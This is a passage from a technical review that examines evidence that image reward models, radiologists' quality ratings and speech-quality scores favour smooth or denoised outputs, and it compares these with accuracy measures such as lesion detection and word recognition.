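The other source, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, offers a theory as well as data. It divides the information in a picture, I(v), into the part that the picture shares with its prompt, I(v;t), and the rest, I(v|t), which includes texture and atmosphere:

I(v) = I(v;t) + I(v|t)

It then approximates CLIP's score as

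score ≈ I(v;t) / √(I(t) × I(v))

where I(t) is the information in the prompt. Suppose the prompt contains 10 units of information and the picture conveys all of them. If the picture contains 40 units in total, the score is 10/√(10 × 40), or 0.5. If a better generator adds another 50 units of texture and scenery, the score falls to 10/√(10 × 90), or 0.33, although the picture still shows everything the prompt asked for. Ba and colleagues argue that reward models built on CLIP or BLIP inherit this penalty.

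The formula treats noise and real detail alike. A blurred copy contains less information than the original and a speckled copy contains more, so the blurred copy should score highest and the speckled copy lowest, as long as the subject stays recognisable. A two-series test could check this, but Ba and colleagues do not report one.

The formula is also questionable because CLIP computes the cosine of the angle between two learned vectors, not a quantity of information, and Ba and colleagues state the approximation without deriving it. They also say that CLIP's training makes its networks extract only the image information needed to match the text. If so, the networks discard much of the extra texture, so it can't lower the score. A penalty for extra objects seems more plausible. Adding a castle behind a cat could move the image vector away from the vector for the caption "a cat", while sharper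 fur might hardly move it.

### Triplets with an assigned ranking

Ba and colleagues built 360,000 sets of three pictures to test and retrain scorers. Each set began with a prompt from Pick-a-Pic and two pictures, one that a user had preferred and one they had rejected. They used language models to add style and detail to the prompt, then generated the third picture from the longer version with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large.

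The dataset ranks the third picture first in every set by rule, and nobody was asked to compare it with the other two. Experts checked 1,000 random items and found that 97% of the prompts and 95% of the images met the dataset's requirements, such as keeping the original idea, but this doesn't establish which picture people would prefer.

The table shows how often each scorer agreed with the users' choices and with the assigned ranking.

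| Scorer | User's choice above the rejected picture | Refined picture above the user's choice |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 64.3% | 52.8% |
| ImageReward | 64.6% | 58.0% |
| HPSv2 | 67.0% | 71.6% |
| PickScore | 74.8% | 75.4% |
| Aesthetic Score | 50.9% | 77.8% |
| ICT-HP (Ba and colleagues) | 66.4% | 100% |

CLIP, ImageReward, HPSv2 and PickScore all scored the refined picture higher more often than not. PickScore did so about as often as it matched users' choices between the older pictures. HPSv2 and PickScore did so far more often than CLIP, so these figures give no evidence that training on human preferences biased the models against refined pictures. ImageReward favoured the refined picture 58.0% of the time. BLIP, the network it was built from, can produce two scores, and ImageReward's rate is close to the 58.3% for one and above the 48.4% for the other.

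These percentages don't show that PickScore rewards detail, either. The refined pictures came from a newer generator and could have had better anatomy and composition. A scorer might have rewarded those improvements while penalising texture. Ba and colleagues didn't match the pictures on anything that affects quality, including error, which can't be matched without a reference.

The 100% for ICT-HP is even less informative, because its training sets always ranked the output of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large first. It could have reached 100% by learning to recognise that generator's style.

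The refined pictures may not have had more fine detail. One refined prompt in the paper asks for an "exquisite gradient background", which would normally be smooth. Ba and colleagues infer richer visual information partly from higher Aesthetic Scores, but the Aesthetic Score is a version of the LAION scorer that Krea accuses of favouring soft textures. It chose the refined picture more often than any other existing scorer in the test. If Krea is right, the refined pictures may be softer than Ba and colleagues suppose, or they may have other qualities that the scorer rewards more.

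### The same comparison within one generator

A more useful comparison in the same paper keeps the generator fixed. Ba and colleagues refined 800 simple prompts and ran both the original and refined versions through six generators. For every generator, the average scores from CLIP, HPSv2, ImageReward and PickScore were all lower for the pictures made from refined prompts.

The table converts two scorers' average score differences into win rates for the refined picture under the Bradley–Terry rule. The CLIP column assumes the usual multiplier of 100.

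| Generator | CLIP | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 6% | 43% |
| SDXL | 5% | 48% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo | 20% | 49% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 10% | 48% |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 20% | 48% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 33% | 47% |

This is the paper's best evidence for a penalty on richer pictures, but it mainly concerns CLIP. PickScore also scored richer pictures lower, but only slightly, especially with the newer generators. HPSv2's average fell by only 0.001 in five of the six cases, the smallest change its rounded scores can show. The consistent direction makes chance a less likely explanation, but the six results aren't independent because every generator received the same 800 prompts. The paper gives no uncertainty intervals.

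Besides changing texture, the refined prompts could add scenery, lighting effects or a different style, any of which might make a picture match the short prompt less well. A tester could separate the effect of texture from these other effects by smoothing a refined picture without changing its objects and scoring both versions.

### What happened after training

Ba and colleagues also trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on several rewards and measured the JPEG size of its outputs.

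| Reward | JPEG size | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 313.10 | – |
| CLIP | 279.98 | −10.6% |
| ICT | 321.39 | +2.6% |
| ICT-HP | 330.23 | +5.5% |
| HP | 334.86 | +7.0% |

ICT measures how fully a picture expresses its prompt, HP scores the picture alone, and ICT-HP multiplies the two scores. Ba and colleagues label the CLIP run, in which file sizes fell, a crash. On a test of whether pictures contain the requested objects, colours and positions, the CLIP-trained generator scored 0.13, down from 0.69 before training. Its smaller files, which could suggest smoothing, therefore came from pictures that had largely stopped following their prompts. The table of file sizes omits HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward, the models that Shen and colleagues criticise. Noise also increases file size, so the increases in the table don't prove a gain in detail.

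The paper's other results for those three models don't support a general tendency towards sparse pictures. In the example images, Ba and colleagues saw more detail but distorted style and colour after training with PickScore, a change of tone and little extra detail with HPSv2, and hardly any improvement with ImageReward. The average on their own ICT-HP score rose slightly from 0.717, to 0.722 with HPSv2 and 0.723 with PickScore, but fell to 0.663 with ImageReward.

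Human judgements support the new reward as a training target. Ten annotators compared pictures for 300 prompts and preferred the HP-trained generator to the original 70.9% of the time and to the PickScore-trained one 61.7% of the time. Even if each prompt counted as only one independent vote, the 95% interval for 70.9% would be about 66% to 76%. This is mild evidence that people don't prefer plainer pictures, but it can't show whether annotators liked the texture, the colours or the composition.

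### A higher reward with less realism

In their own experiments, Shen and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator, in several ways with HPSv2.1 as the reward. The existing methods ReFL, DRaFT and DanceGRPO train the generator to raise the ordinary score. Direct-Align, which Shen and colleagues developed, does the same, and SRPO combines Direct-Align with a different reward formula.

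Trained annotators then rated pictures for 500 prompts, with five annotators for each prompt. The last two columns give the percentage of ratings that were "excellent", the highest of four grades.

| Training | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | Realism | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.289 | 22.671 | 8.2% | 5.3% |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 22.975 | 5.5% | 3.1% |
| DRaFT | 0.296 | 22.932 | 8.3% | 4.7% |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 22.803 | 5.3% | 3.7% |
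| Direct-Align | 0.294 | 23.030 | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 23.040 | 38.9% | 29.4% |

With a multiplier of 100, ReFL's gain of 0.009 on HPSv2.1 corresponds to beating the original generator about 71% of the time. Yet the share of annotators' realism ratings that were top ratings fell from 8.2% to 5.5% with ReFL. The paper gives no confidence intervals. The fall would be nearly four standard errors if all 2,500 ratings per method were independent, but about 1.7 if the five ratings of each picture were always identical, so the evidence is somewhere between strong and suggestive.

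The result shows that a generator's HPSv2.1 score can rise without its images looking more realistic, and perhaps while they look less so. It doesn't identify smoothing as the cause, since oversaturated colours or glossy surfaces could also make a picture look artificial. Shen and colleagues point to excessive gloss and pronounced edge highlights in their DanceGRPO examples, and the highlights are closer to false sharpness than to lost detail. The training method matters too, since DRaFT raised the score almost as much as ReFL but with no fall in realism.

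SRPO's results are hard to reconcile with a strong penalty for detail in either HPSv2.1 or PickScore. Shen and colleagues report that SRPO improved both realism and texture, while its average HPSv2.1 score was the same as the original generator's. Its PickScore was the highest in the table, with a lead over the original that corresponds to a win rate of 59%. However, other improvements could have offset a penalty for texture. Annotators rated "detail complexity and richness" separately, but the main results give figures only for realism, aesthetics and overall quality.

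SRPO gets a different signal from the same reward model by scoring each picture under two versions of its prompt:

reward = score with "Realistic photo" added − score with "CG Render" added

If smoothing raises both scores by 0.3, their difference stays the same and the generator gains nothing by smoothing. Any other bias that doesn't depend on the added words cancels too. Comparing Direct-Align with SRPO is more informative than comparing ReFL with SRPO because it keeps much of the training procedure the same. In that comparison, top ratings for realism rose from 5.9% to 38.9%. HPSv2.1 evidently can help a generator become more realistic, but its ordinary score didn't do so here. The cancelled bias may have included smoothness, colour, gloss or all of these.

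Shen and colleagues used PickScore to train an image generator on the early, late or all steps of its denoising process. For each of 200 prompts, annotators compared the three resulting images and marked the worst one if any was too saturated, too smooth or lacking in detail. Images from late-step training were marked most often, and Shen and colleagues suggest that the generator had overfitted to PickScore's preference for smooth images.

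The question can't support that explanation, because a mark might indicate too much colour rather than too little texture. The comparison also changed the training steps but kept PickScore as the reward. Training only on late steps, which control fine texture, might damage texture under many rewards.

In the supplement, Shen and colleagues did part of a noise test. To adapt SRPO to an aesthetic scorer that doesn't use prompts, they added a little noise to generated pictures and scored both the clean and the noisy copies. They used the noisy score as a penalty in training and show example pictures in which this reduced the artefacts. They did not publish the two sets of scores, which would have shown how much the scorer penalised that level of noise. Also scoring blurred copies with the same amount of error would have allowed a comparison of blur and noise.

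### Smooth skin and natural texture as separate scores

Face retouching needs a finer distinction, since customers may want smoother skin without losing their pores and moles. In *BeautyGRPO* (2026), Yang, Lin and colleagues built a preference dataset of 10,000 pairs of retouched portraits, each pair with the original photograph. Three models that can read images gave every pair separate scores for skin smoothing and texture quality, as well as for blemish removal, clarity and identity preservation. Trained annotators audited the scores, and senior experts settled disagreements.

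With separate scores, raters can record a trade-off that a single label hides. If a retouching program removes spots but also flattens the texture of the whole cheek, raters can reward it for removing the spots and mark it down for losing the texture.

Yang and colleagues then trained an image editor with a reward model based on these labels. In a study with 100 participants and 20 portraits, each person saw the original and five retouched versions and chose a favourite. The new editor received 63.25% of the votes, and the runner-up received 12%. Two specialised retouching programs, which Yang and colleagues criticise for erasing skin texture, received 6.5% and 8.5%.

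If that criticism is fair, people didn't simply choose the smoothest face. But the programs also differed in how well they removed blemishes and preserved the person's identity, and the paper doesn't report how much texture each one kept. The original photograph can't serve as a full reference, because removing a blemish is the purpose of the edit but would count as an error.

The training method also affected the texture. When Yang and colleagues used the same reward model with FlowGRPO, an existing method that adds random variation while the editor explores, the faces became visibly noisy. They reduced the noise by steering the editor towards highly rated examples. A noisy or waxy result after training is therefore weak evidence about the reward model unless the tester has tried more than one training method.

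### Requests for blurred or unattractive pictures

A reward model might favour polished pictures even when the user has asked for something else. In the test described earlier, which Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) report in *Aesthetic Alignment Risks Assimilation*, HPSv3 usually gave the lower score to the picture that better fitted a request for unattractive qualities.

The researchers asked a language model to add two to four faults to each of 300 ordinary captions. The faults came from the "bad" end of scales for qualities such as clarity, lighting, colour and fine detail. Some requests therefore involved blur or poor detail, but the reported accuracies combine every kind of fault, so we can't tell from HPSv3's low accuracy whether it penalised blur, noise, dull colours or gloomy subjects.

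A language model supplied the answers treated as correct. Guo and colleagues checked it against 18 people, who labelled 40 images between them. After they removed ties, the model agreed with the human answers 92.3% of the time. Even if that left 39 images, the 95% interval would run from about 80% to 97%. GPT-5, a second judge, agreed with the first model 85.3% of the time, almost the same rate as PickScore (85.1%). PickScore's apparent errors on this test may therefore partly reflect disagreement about the right answer.

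Most of the published F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, imply that the deliberately flawed picture was the right answer in the great majority of pairs. Accuracy is then close to a win rate for flawed pictures, so a scorer that rated blurred or noisy pictures higher whatever the prompt would be very accurate. Including more pairs in which the attractive picture was the right answer would reveal this bias.

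Guo and colleagues also tested generators, measuring how often each one's response to the altered prompt fitted it better than an ordinary picture did.

| Generator | Further training | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | None | 56.0% |
| DanceFlux | HPSv2.1 and CLIP | 36.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | None | 70.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | PickScore | 68.7% |
| FLUX.1 Krea | Krea's own preferences | 78.3% |

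"None" means no training beyond the released version. The fall for DanceFlux was highly significant, while the change after PickScore training was not (p = 0.57). This fits the earlier evidence that HPSv2 and PickScore can shift a generator's outputs in different directions, though the two experiments used different generators and training methods.

FLUX.1 Krea did best of these five, but it started from a less processed version of FLUX than FLUX.1-dev. Its lead over DanceFlux could come from that starting point rather than from Krea's preference data. In a follow-up test, Guo and colleagues gave both generators a flawed picture to rework under the same flawed prompt. HPSv3 scores rose by an average of 3.13 with DanceFlux and 2.18 with FLUX.1 Krea, so both made the picture more conventional. The scores don't show whether the generators removed noise, restored sharpness or changed the colours.

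### Krea's accounts of preference tuning

Krea's 2025 post argues against averaging users' tastes. One user may love fashion photography and another minimalist drawings, and a model trained on both their preferences may satisfy neither. For the final tuning of FLUX.1 Krea, the company relied on preference labels from annotators who knew the model's weaknesses. It reported that existing public preference datasets had led to unexpected behaviour. The post describes the practical experience of developers who examined many outputs, not a controlled comparison between two sets of labels.

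Krea had earlier criticised LAION Aesthetics for favouring blurred backgrounds. The company's 2026 *Krea 2 Technical Report*, by Lee, Millon and colleagues, says that automatic quality filters may also reject a blurry photograph, even if the photographer intended the motion blur or softness. These statements can both be true, since a scorer may reward a soft background behind a sharp face and penalise blur across the whole picture. A test that blurs every region equally would miss that difference.

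The report also describes several ways a generator can gain or lose texture without influence from a reward model. In early training, Krea used Laplacian filters to remove images with extreme texture or noise, which may also have removed some detailed photographs. Lee and colleagues rejected one image compressor because its reconstruction error put a hard limit on the fine detail their generator could produce.

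In Krea's runs, preference training itself eventually produced high-frequency artefacts, the opposite of smoothing. Lee and colleagues used a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a generator on preferred and rejected pictures without a separate reward model. DPO widens the gap between the two pictures' likelihoods, and it can do this by making both less likely. If the log-likelihood falls by 1 for the preferred picture and by 3 for the rejected one, the gap widens by 2, but the generator is now less likely to produce the picture that people preferred. This drift led to the artefacts, so the company changed the training objective to limit it.

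Those artefacts are added variation, and Lee and colleagues attribute them to the optimisation, not to annotators who liked noise.

### How the designs compare

The table compares these studies with four requirements for a test of smoothing bias. The third column shows whether people judged the same pairs as the scorer.

| Study | Matched on error? | Noise tested? | Same pairs judged by people? | Uncertainty given? |
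|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krea's 2025 remarks, in *the rise of opinionated models* | No | No | No | No |
| Ba and colleagues | No | No | Only the two older pictures in each triplet | No |
| Shen and colleagues | No | No, noisy copies served only as a training penalty | Partly, through ratings of single pictures | No |
| Yang and colleagues | No | No | Yes, people audited the models' labels | No |
| Guo and colleagues | No | Not separately from other faults | Only a check on 40 images | Significance tests for generators, no intervals for reward models |
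| Lee and colleagues | No | No | No scorer comparison reported | No |

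## What tests have found where the truth can be checked

The image-generation studies had no originals, so they couldn't show whether people preferred the more accurate picture. Accuracy can be checked in other fields, where radiologists can compare what they saw in a scan with later scans of the same patient, and researchers can compare the words listeners heard with the script.

### Rated quality and missed tumours

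A CT scanner sends X-rays through the body from many angles, and a program turns the measurements into pictures. The traditional program, filtered back projection, leaves a lot of noise when the radiation dose is low. Iterative reconstruction removes some of the noise but can make the picture look blotchy or plastic. Deep-learning reconstruction removes more of it, using a network trained on low-dose and high-dose scans. Hospitals want to lower the dose, so they need to know whether the cleaner pictures still show small tumours.

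In *Reduced-Dose Deep Learning Reconstruction for Abdominal CT of Liver Metastases*, Jensen, Gupta and colleagues (2022) scanned 51 people with colorectal cancer that had spread to the liver. Each person had two scans in the same breath hold, one at the standard dose reconstructed with filtered back projection and one at a 65% lower dose reconstructed with deep learning. Three radiologists searched both scans for lesions and rated the image quality.

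They rated the low-dose pictures higher (p < 0.001) but missed more lesions in them. Of the 65 lesions no larger than 5 mm, they found 63 (96.9%) in the standard-dose pictures and 47 (72.3%) in the low-dose ones. They correctly characterised 80.1% of all 161 lesions at the standard dose and 67.1% at the low dose. They also reported less confidence in their findings at the low dose.

A reward model trained on those quality ratings would learn to give higher scores to the images in which radiologists missed more lesions. But the study doesn't show that smoothing hid those lesions, because the dose and the reconstruction method changed together. A scan made with fewer X-rays contains less information, whatever program processes it. *Detection of Colorectal Hepatic Metastases Is Superior at Standard Radiation Dose CT* (Jensen, Wagner-Bartak and colleagues, 2019) had already found that iterative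 reconstruction couldn't make up for a modest cut in dose.

Njølstad, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning reconstruction for detection of liver lesions*, separated the two changes. They scanned 44 patients at three doses and reconstructed every scan twice, once with an iterative method and once with deep learning at its strongest setting. Two radiologists searched for lesions without knowing the dose or the method. A third established which lesions were real, using the standard-dose scans and all of each patient's earlier and later imaging. The table shows how many lesions at least one of the two radiologists found.

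| Lesion size (number) | Standard dose: iterative | Standard dose: deep learning | Medium dose: iterative | Medium dose: deep learning | Low dose: iterative | Low dose: deep learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10 mm (115) | 104 | 105 | 92 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Over 5 to 10 mm (169) | 142 | 142 | 98 | 99 | 81 | 89 |
| 5 mm or less (64) | 43 | 42 | 32 | 29 | 21 | 16 |
| All (348) | 289 | 289 | 222 | 227 | 201 | 205 |

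The radiologists missed many more lesions when the dose was lowered, but the choice of program made no significant difference at any dose. This suggests that the lower dose also caused most of the losses in detection in Jensen and colleagues' study, although that study used a different baseline and higher doses. The ratings were still misleading, because the radiologists rated images higher when noise was removed and their ratings didn't reflect the missing information.

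With deep learning, the radiologists found fewer of the smallest lesions at every dose and usually more of the larger ones. This could be because smoothing blurred tiny spots while making bigger ones easier to see, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

Njølstad and colleagues measured noise but didn't collect quality ratings. With deep learning, noise was 40.3% lower and the contrast-to-noise ratio, a common measure of CT quality, was 67.0% higher. The second figure adds almost no information to the first, because the ratio divides the difference in brightness between liver and muscle by the noise. Cutting the noise by 40.3% therefore raises the ratio by 1/(1 − 0.403) − 1, or about 68%, even if the image shows no additional lesion. Like the measures without a reference described earlier, the ratio can rise while small structures disappear.

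### When ratings and detection agree

In other studies, radiologists preferred the deep-learning images and found more in them. For *Low-dose liver CT*, Caruso, De Santis and colleagues (2023) reconstructed the same scans of 50 patients in several ways, so the dose couldn't affect the comparison. Two radiologists agreed on a quality score from 1 to 5 for each of four versions.

| Reconstruction | Measured noise | Median quality score |
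|---|---|---|
| Iterative, 50% strength | 21.2 | 4 |
| Deep learning, medium | 15.0 | 5 |
| Iterative, 100% strength | 11.9 | 3 |
| Deep learning, high | 10.6 | 4 |

The radiologists' quality scores rose as the noise fell to 15.0, then dropped as it fell further. The iterative method at full strength scored worst. The radiologists evidently disliked both heavy noise and heavy smoothing. A straight-line regression could miss this rise and fall in the scores.

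Detection agreed with the ratings in the one comparison Caruso and colleagues made. Of 33 lesions no larger than 5 mm, the radiologists found 32 with medium-strength deep learning and 26 with the iterative method at 50% (p = 0.031). They didn't search the high-strength pictures, so it's unclear whether the lower rating for those was justified. The breakdown by lesion type also needs caution, because 2 of the 33 small lesions are listed as malignant for one method and 8 for the other, although the lesions were the same.

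In *Deep learning CT reconstruction improves liver metastases detection*, Kanan, Pereira and colleagues (2024) tested deep learning reconstruction up to its strongest setting. They made four versions of scans from 121 patients, one with iterative reconstruction and three with deep learning reconstruction at increasing strength. Two radiologists rated the quality of each version and counted up to ten metastases (tumours that have spread from elsewhere) per patient, with a month between sessions to limit memory effects. Both gave higher quality ratings at each step up in strength, but their counts did not follow the same pattern.

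| Reader | Iterative | Deep learning, low | Deep learning, medium | Deep learning, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 673 | 679 | 680 | 686 |
| Senior | 686 | 674 | 674 | 733 |

The junior reader's counts didn't differ significantly, and the senior reader's rose only at the highest strength. So the ratings improved from the iterative version to medium-strength deep learning without a matching gain in detection.

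Some of the senior reader's extra findings could have been false alarms, so a higher count isn't necessarily more accurate. Kanan and colleagues checked only the patients in whom both readers found more with one method than with the other. They confirmed additional metastases in ten patients with strong deep learning, which produced the smoother images, and in one patient with the iterative method. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1% of the time.

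Both readers also scored the low setting higher for noise reduction than the iterative method, even though the low setting left slightly more measured noise (17.2 against 16.0). They may have been responding to the texture of the noise.

*Deep learning reconstruction enhances image quality in contrast-enhanced CT venography* compared deep-learning images of blood clots in the leg veins with images made by older methods. All three readers rated the overall quality of the deep-learning images higher, and two thought they showed the clots more clearly, but none detected significantly more clots with them. One of those two readers found 60% of the clots with deep learning and 65% with each older method. The reported sensitivities are all multiples of 5%, as they would be with 20 clots, and a sample that small could easily miss a real difference.

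*Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases* compared ordinary deep-learning reconstruction with a version that also sharpens the picture. All three readers rated the overall quality of the sharper version highly, and it improved detection of metastases, so ratings and accuracy both favoured more detail.

### Phantoms with known targets

A phantom is an object built to imitate part of the body. Its makers know exactly where its lesions are, so nobody has to infer the truth from later scans. In *Low-contrast detectability and potential for radiation dose reduction*, Njølstad, Jensen and colleagues (2022) used a phantom of the abdomen with faint lesions 4 to 8 mm across. They scanned it at five doses and reconstructed the scans in five ways. Twenty readers each saw 600 pairs of small images, one with lesions and one without, and chose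 the one that seemed to contain lesions. Guessing would give the right answer half the time.

The share of correct choices was 5.2 percentage points higher with strong deep learning than with the iterative method at a dose of 5 mGy (milligrays, a unit of radiation dose), and 9.8 points higher at 10 mGy. After adjusting for dose and type of lesion, the odds of a correct choice were 2.23 times as high with strong deep learning (95% interval 1.76 to 2.81). In the later patient study, which compared the same two programs at similar doses, the odds of detecting a lesion were only 1.11 times as high (0.82 to 1.49).

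The difference between the two tasks probably explains much of this gap. The phantom's background is uniform, so a denoiser has almost no fine detail to destroy apart from the lesions themselves. A real liver contains vessels and bile ducts that can hide a lesion or look like one, and a radiologist has to search all of it. A phantom with a plain background therefore tests noise removal well but is poor at showing whether a denoiser also removes detail.

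*Low-contrast lesion detection in neck CT* made the task harder by using realistic neck phantoms and asking readers to mark where the lesion was. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, readers again did best with deep learning, scoring 0.724, compared with 0.696 with iterative reconstruction and 0.671 with filtered back projection. When the score also required the right location, the figures were 0.407, 0.338 and 0.313 respectively.

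Phantoms also allow an exchange rate based on detection performance instead of preference. Njølstad and colleagues fitted a curve of detection against dose for each program, then found the doses at which two programs gave equal detection. Strong deep learning at 4.4 mGy matched filtered back projection at 10 mGy, an apparent dose reduction of 56%.

A tester could collect quality ratings on the same pictures and find the doses at which the ratings are equal. If deep learning at 2.5 mGy got the same rating as filtered back projection at 10 mGy, the ratings would imply a dose reduction of 75%, and the excess over 56% would measure how far readers overvalue the clean look. Jensen and colleagues' patient data suggest such an excess. The readers preferred the deep-learning pictures even with 65% less radiation, but that reduction was already too large for the smallest lesions.

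### Adding noise back to MRI scans

Some MRI developers have worried about the opposite reaction, that readers would find a reconstruction too smooth. Anuroop Sriram and colleagues, who published a widely used network for faster MRI in 2020, noted that training it on a standard similarity measure tended to produce overly smooth images even when the diagnostic content survived. To make the finished images look sharper, they added a little random noise, with less in dark areas, where it might obscure something, and more in bright ones. They set the amount by eye.

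This noise can't restore anatomy. In the earlier example of a restoration program, the average of the plausible originals had a detail gain of 0.8, an error of 20 and a variance of 80, compared with a variance of 100 for the true picture. Adding independent noise with a variance of 20 raises the total variance to 100. The gain stays at 0.8 and the error doubles to 40, the same as for a random draw from the plausible originals.

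A tester could give radiologists the same scans with and without the added noise and record both their ratings and their findings. If radiologists prefer the scans with added noise, they are accepting extra error for a more natural look, which is the reverse of a smoothing bias. If they also find more lesions in those scans, the noise has a practical use that squared error doesn't measure. Sriram and colleagues' adjustment by eye can't distinguish these cases.

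### Speech: separate scores for noise and distortion

Noise suppressors clean up speech in phone calls and hearing aids. A strong one can remove quiet parts of the speech, such as the hiss of an "s", along with the noise. A single overall score would not show that trade-off, just as it does not for retouched portraits.

In ITU-T P.835, a test method from the International Telecommunication Union, listeners give three scores from 1 to 5. They rate how distorted the voice is and how intrusive the background is, concentrating on one at a time, and then rate the overall quality. Testers vary whether the voice or the background comes first, because the order could affect the answers.

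The method also includes reference recordings with known amounts of background noise, speech distortion, or both. Because the testers vary the two independently, they can check that listeners use the scales properly. More noise should lower the background score and leave the voice score about the same, and more distortion should do the reverse. This resembles the two-series test for pictures, with speech distortion in place of lost detail.

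With three scores, a tester can estimate how listeners trade noise against distortion. Suppose a regression gives

overall = constant + 0.5 × voice + 0.4 × background

A suppressor that raises the background score by 1.5 and lowers the voice score by 1 would raise the overall score by 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. A developer who looked only at the overall score would count this as an improvement.

Yi Hu and Philipos Loizou used P.835 in 2007 to compare 13 noise suppressors. They found that voice distortion affected overall quality more than background noise did, which is evidence against a simple preference for silence. But clear-sounding speech isn't always easy to understand, and P.835 doesn't measure whether listeners heard the right words.

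In another 2007 study, Hu and Loizou tested whether noise suppressors help people recognise speech. They mixed speech with four kinds of noise at two levels, processed it with eight suppressors and asked people with normal hearing to identify what they heard. No suppressor significantly improved recognition, except in one noise condition. The suppressors with the best overall quality in earlier tests weren't the ones that best preserved intelligibility, and one family of methods that had done worst on quality did well on intelligibility.

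So quality ratings can favour a suppressor that leaves listeners understanding less than they would with another one. This evidence is limited because different listeners supplied the quality and recognition scores, and these suppressors predate today's neural networks. Microsoft took the risk seriously enough in its 2022 noise-suppression contest to rank entries on a combination of P.835 ratings and a speech recogniser's word accuracy. However, a recogniser may make errors because of processing artefacts that people ignore.

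A more direct test would be to run one noise suppressor at increasing strength and plot both the overall rating and the share of words that listeners get right. If ratings peak at a stronger setting than word recognition does, listeners are rewarding noise removal that makes them miss words. If ratings peak at a weaker setting, they are marking down processing that helps them recognise words.

### Super-resolution judged against the input

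Song and colleagues, who developed *RefReward-SR*, built a preference dataset for super-resolution in which annotators saw the small input picture beside the enlargements. The small picture acts as a partial reference. An annotator who sees a brick wall in it can reject an enlargement that shows smooth concrete, but can't tell whether the enlargement has the bricks in the right places if the picture is too small to show them individually.

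The dataset, RefSR-18K, contains 4,699 groups of four pictures. Each group was drawn at random from the outputs of eight generative programs and the true original, which was unlabelled. At least three annotators ranked each group on consistency with the small picture and freedom from implausible content. Under the instructions, looking "naturally smooth and distortion-free" is a merit in a scene, but a lack of natural texture is a fault.

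Song and colleagues then trained a model to reproduce the rankings, with both pictures as input. The table shows how often the model and existing measures agreed with the annotators on pairs from 200 groups. The last column uses new groups of four pictures for the same 200 scenes, and two pictures in each group came from programs absent from the model's training data.

| Judge | Familiar programs | Two unfamiliar programs |
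|---|---|---|
| Annotators with each other | 84.7% | 81.8% |
| RefReward-SR | 85.0% | 80.2% |
| LPIPS (uses the original) | 62.5% | 58.8% |
| MUSIQ (no reference) | 60.9% | 57.6% |
| CLIPIQA (no reference) | 54.0% | 56.9% |
| PSNR (uses the original) | 41.8% | 35.5% |

The new model agreed with annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. But these were relatively clear cases, because the researchers had removed groups in which the pictures were almost equally good or the annotators disagreed strongly. They also rejected about half the candidate annotators, keeping those who agreed closely with experts. If the experts disliked blur more than most people do, the dataset would reflect that dislike. The agreement figures don't show how the model would treat an equal-error pair.

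PSNR's results are evidence against a preference for smoothness, since people often chose the picture with more squared error. PSNR ranked the annotators' favourite first in 45.0% of the groups with familiar programs and 25.5% of the others. If the random selection was even, the original was in about 44% and 22% of those groups, and PSNR always ranks it first. Its successes may therefore have come almost entirely from groups that included the original. It ranked the annotators' least favourite picture last in under 10% of groups, compared with about 25% by chance. But all eight programs add made-up texture, so none supplied the very smooth, low-error pictures needed to test the preference properly.

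Annotators usually preferred the original to an enlargement containing invented detail. They chose the enlargement in 12.8% of comparisons with HYPIR and 14.2% with LucidFlux, two leading programs.

### Do measures without a reference reward false sharpness?

Song and colleagues argue that measures without a reference reward sharp but unfaithful detail. The agreement table supports this only weakly, because MUSIQ did almost as well as LPIPS, which uses the original. Stronger evidence comes from their experiments training a super-resolution program on a reward with three parts: RefReward-SR, closeness to the original as measured by LPIPS (lower is closer), and DeQA, a quality score that penalises blur and noise. They then left out one part at a time.

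| Reward | LPIPS | MUSIQ | CLIPIQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.3376 | 68.70 | 0.6221 |
| All three parts | 0.3202 | 71.70 | 0.7007 |
| Without LPIPS | 0.4026 | 74.55 | 0.7434 |
| Without DeQA | 0.2967 | 69.02 | 0.6153 |

Without the LPIPS part of the reward, the program's outputs became less faithful to the originals, while both no-reference scores reached their highest values. A developer who watched only those scores would have chosen the least faithful version. Leaving out RefReward-SR also raised both scores above their full-reward values, but the researchers saw twisted structures in the outputs.

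The last row shows the opposite fault. With DeQA left out of the reward, the program's outputs were closest to the originals by LPIPS, but Song and colleagues report that their details became blurry. RefReward-SR was still part of that reward, so it evidently didn't prevent the blur. It may be insensitive to fine detail because it was trained on judgements of objects and structures. The blur series from the two-series test would show whether it scores blurred images higher than sharp ones.

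In a separate study, 15 volunteers compared enlargements of 20 pictures, again with the small picture in view. The program trained on the full reward won 72.7% of its comparisons, and the version from DP2O-SR, described earlier, won 67.1%. On real photographs, the DP2O-SR version had the higher MUSIQ and CLIPIQA scores, so people's choices again differed from the rankings those measures gave.

### 3D faces with no true shapes

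*Sculpting NeRF Geometry* (Moore, Gong and Hodgkinson, 2026) shows what happens when this kind of check is missing. The paper uses EG3D, which learns to generate three-dimensional faces from ordinary photographs. EG3D stores each face as a neural radiance field (NeRF), which gives the colour and density at every point in space. The pictures look realistic, but the shapes underneath can have grooves and bumps, especially around the nose and the sides of the face.

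One of the researchers looked at small batches of shapes and picked the best and worst of each, which gave 4,346 pairs. The team trained a reward model on these choices and used it to tune the generator. They then showed 17 people 40 faces, each in a version from before tuning and one from after. Of the 680 answers, 74.4% favoured the tuned shape, 20.7% the original, and the rest neither. The sides of the face and the nose were smoother after tuning.

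Nobody can know whether the tuned shapes were more accurate, because the generated faces don't belong to real people. People may have preferred the tuned shapes because real faces don't have those grooves, because bumps look unpleasant, or because they couldn't tell that real relief was missing. The study contains some evidence for and against greater accuracy. In one example, tuning added glasses that were visible in the picture but missing from the shape, which made the shape more accurate. But the variation in facial depth between faces fell by about a third after tuning, from 0.0090 to 0.0059.

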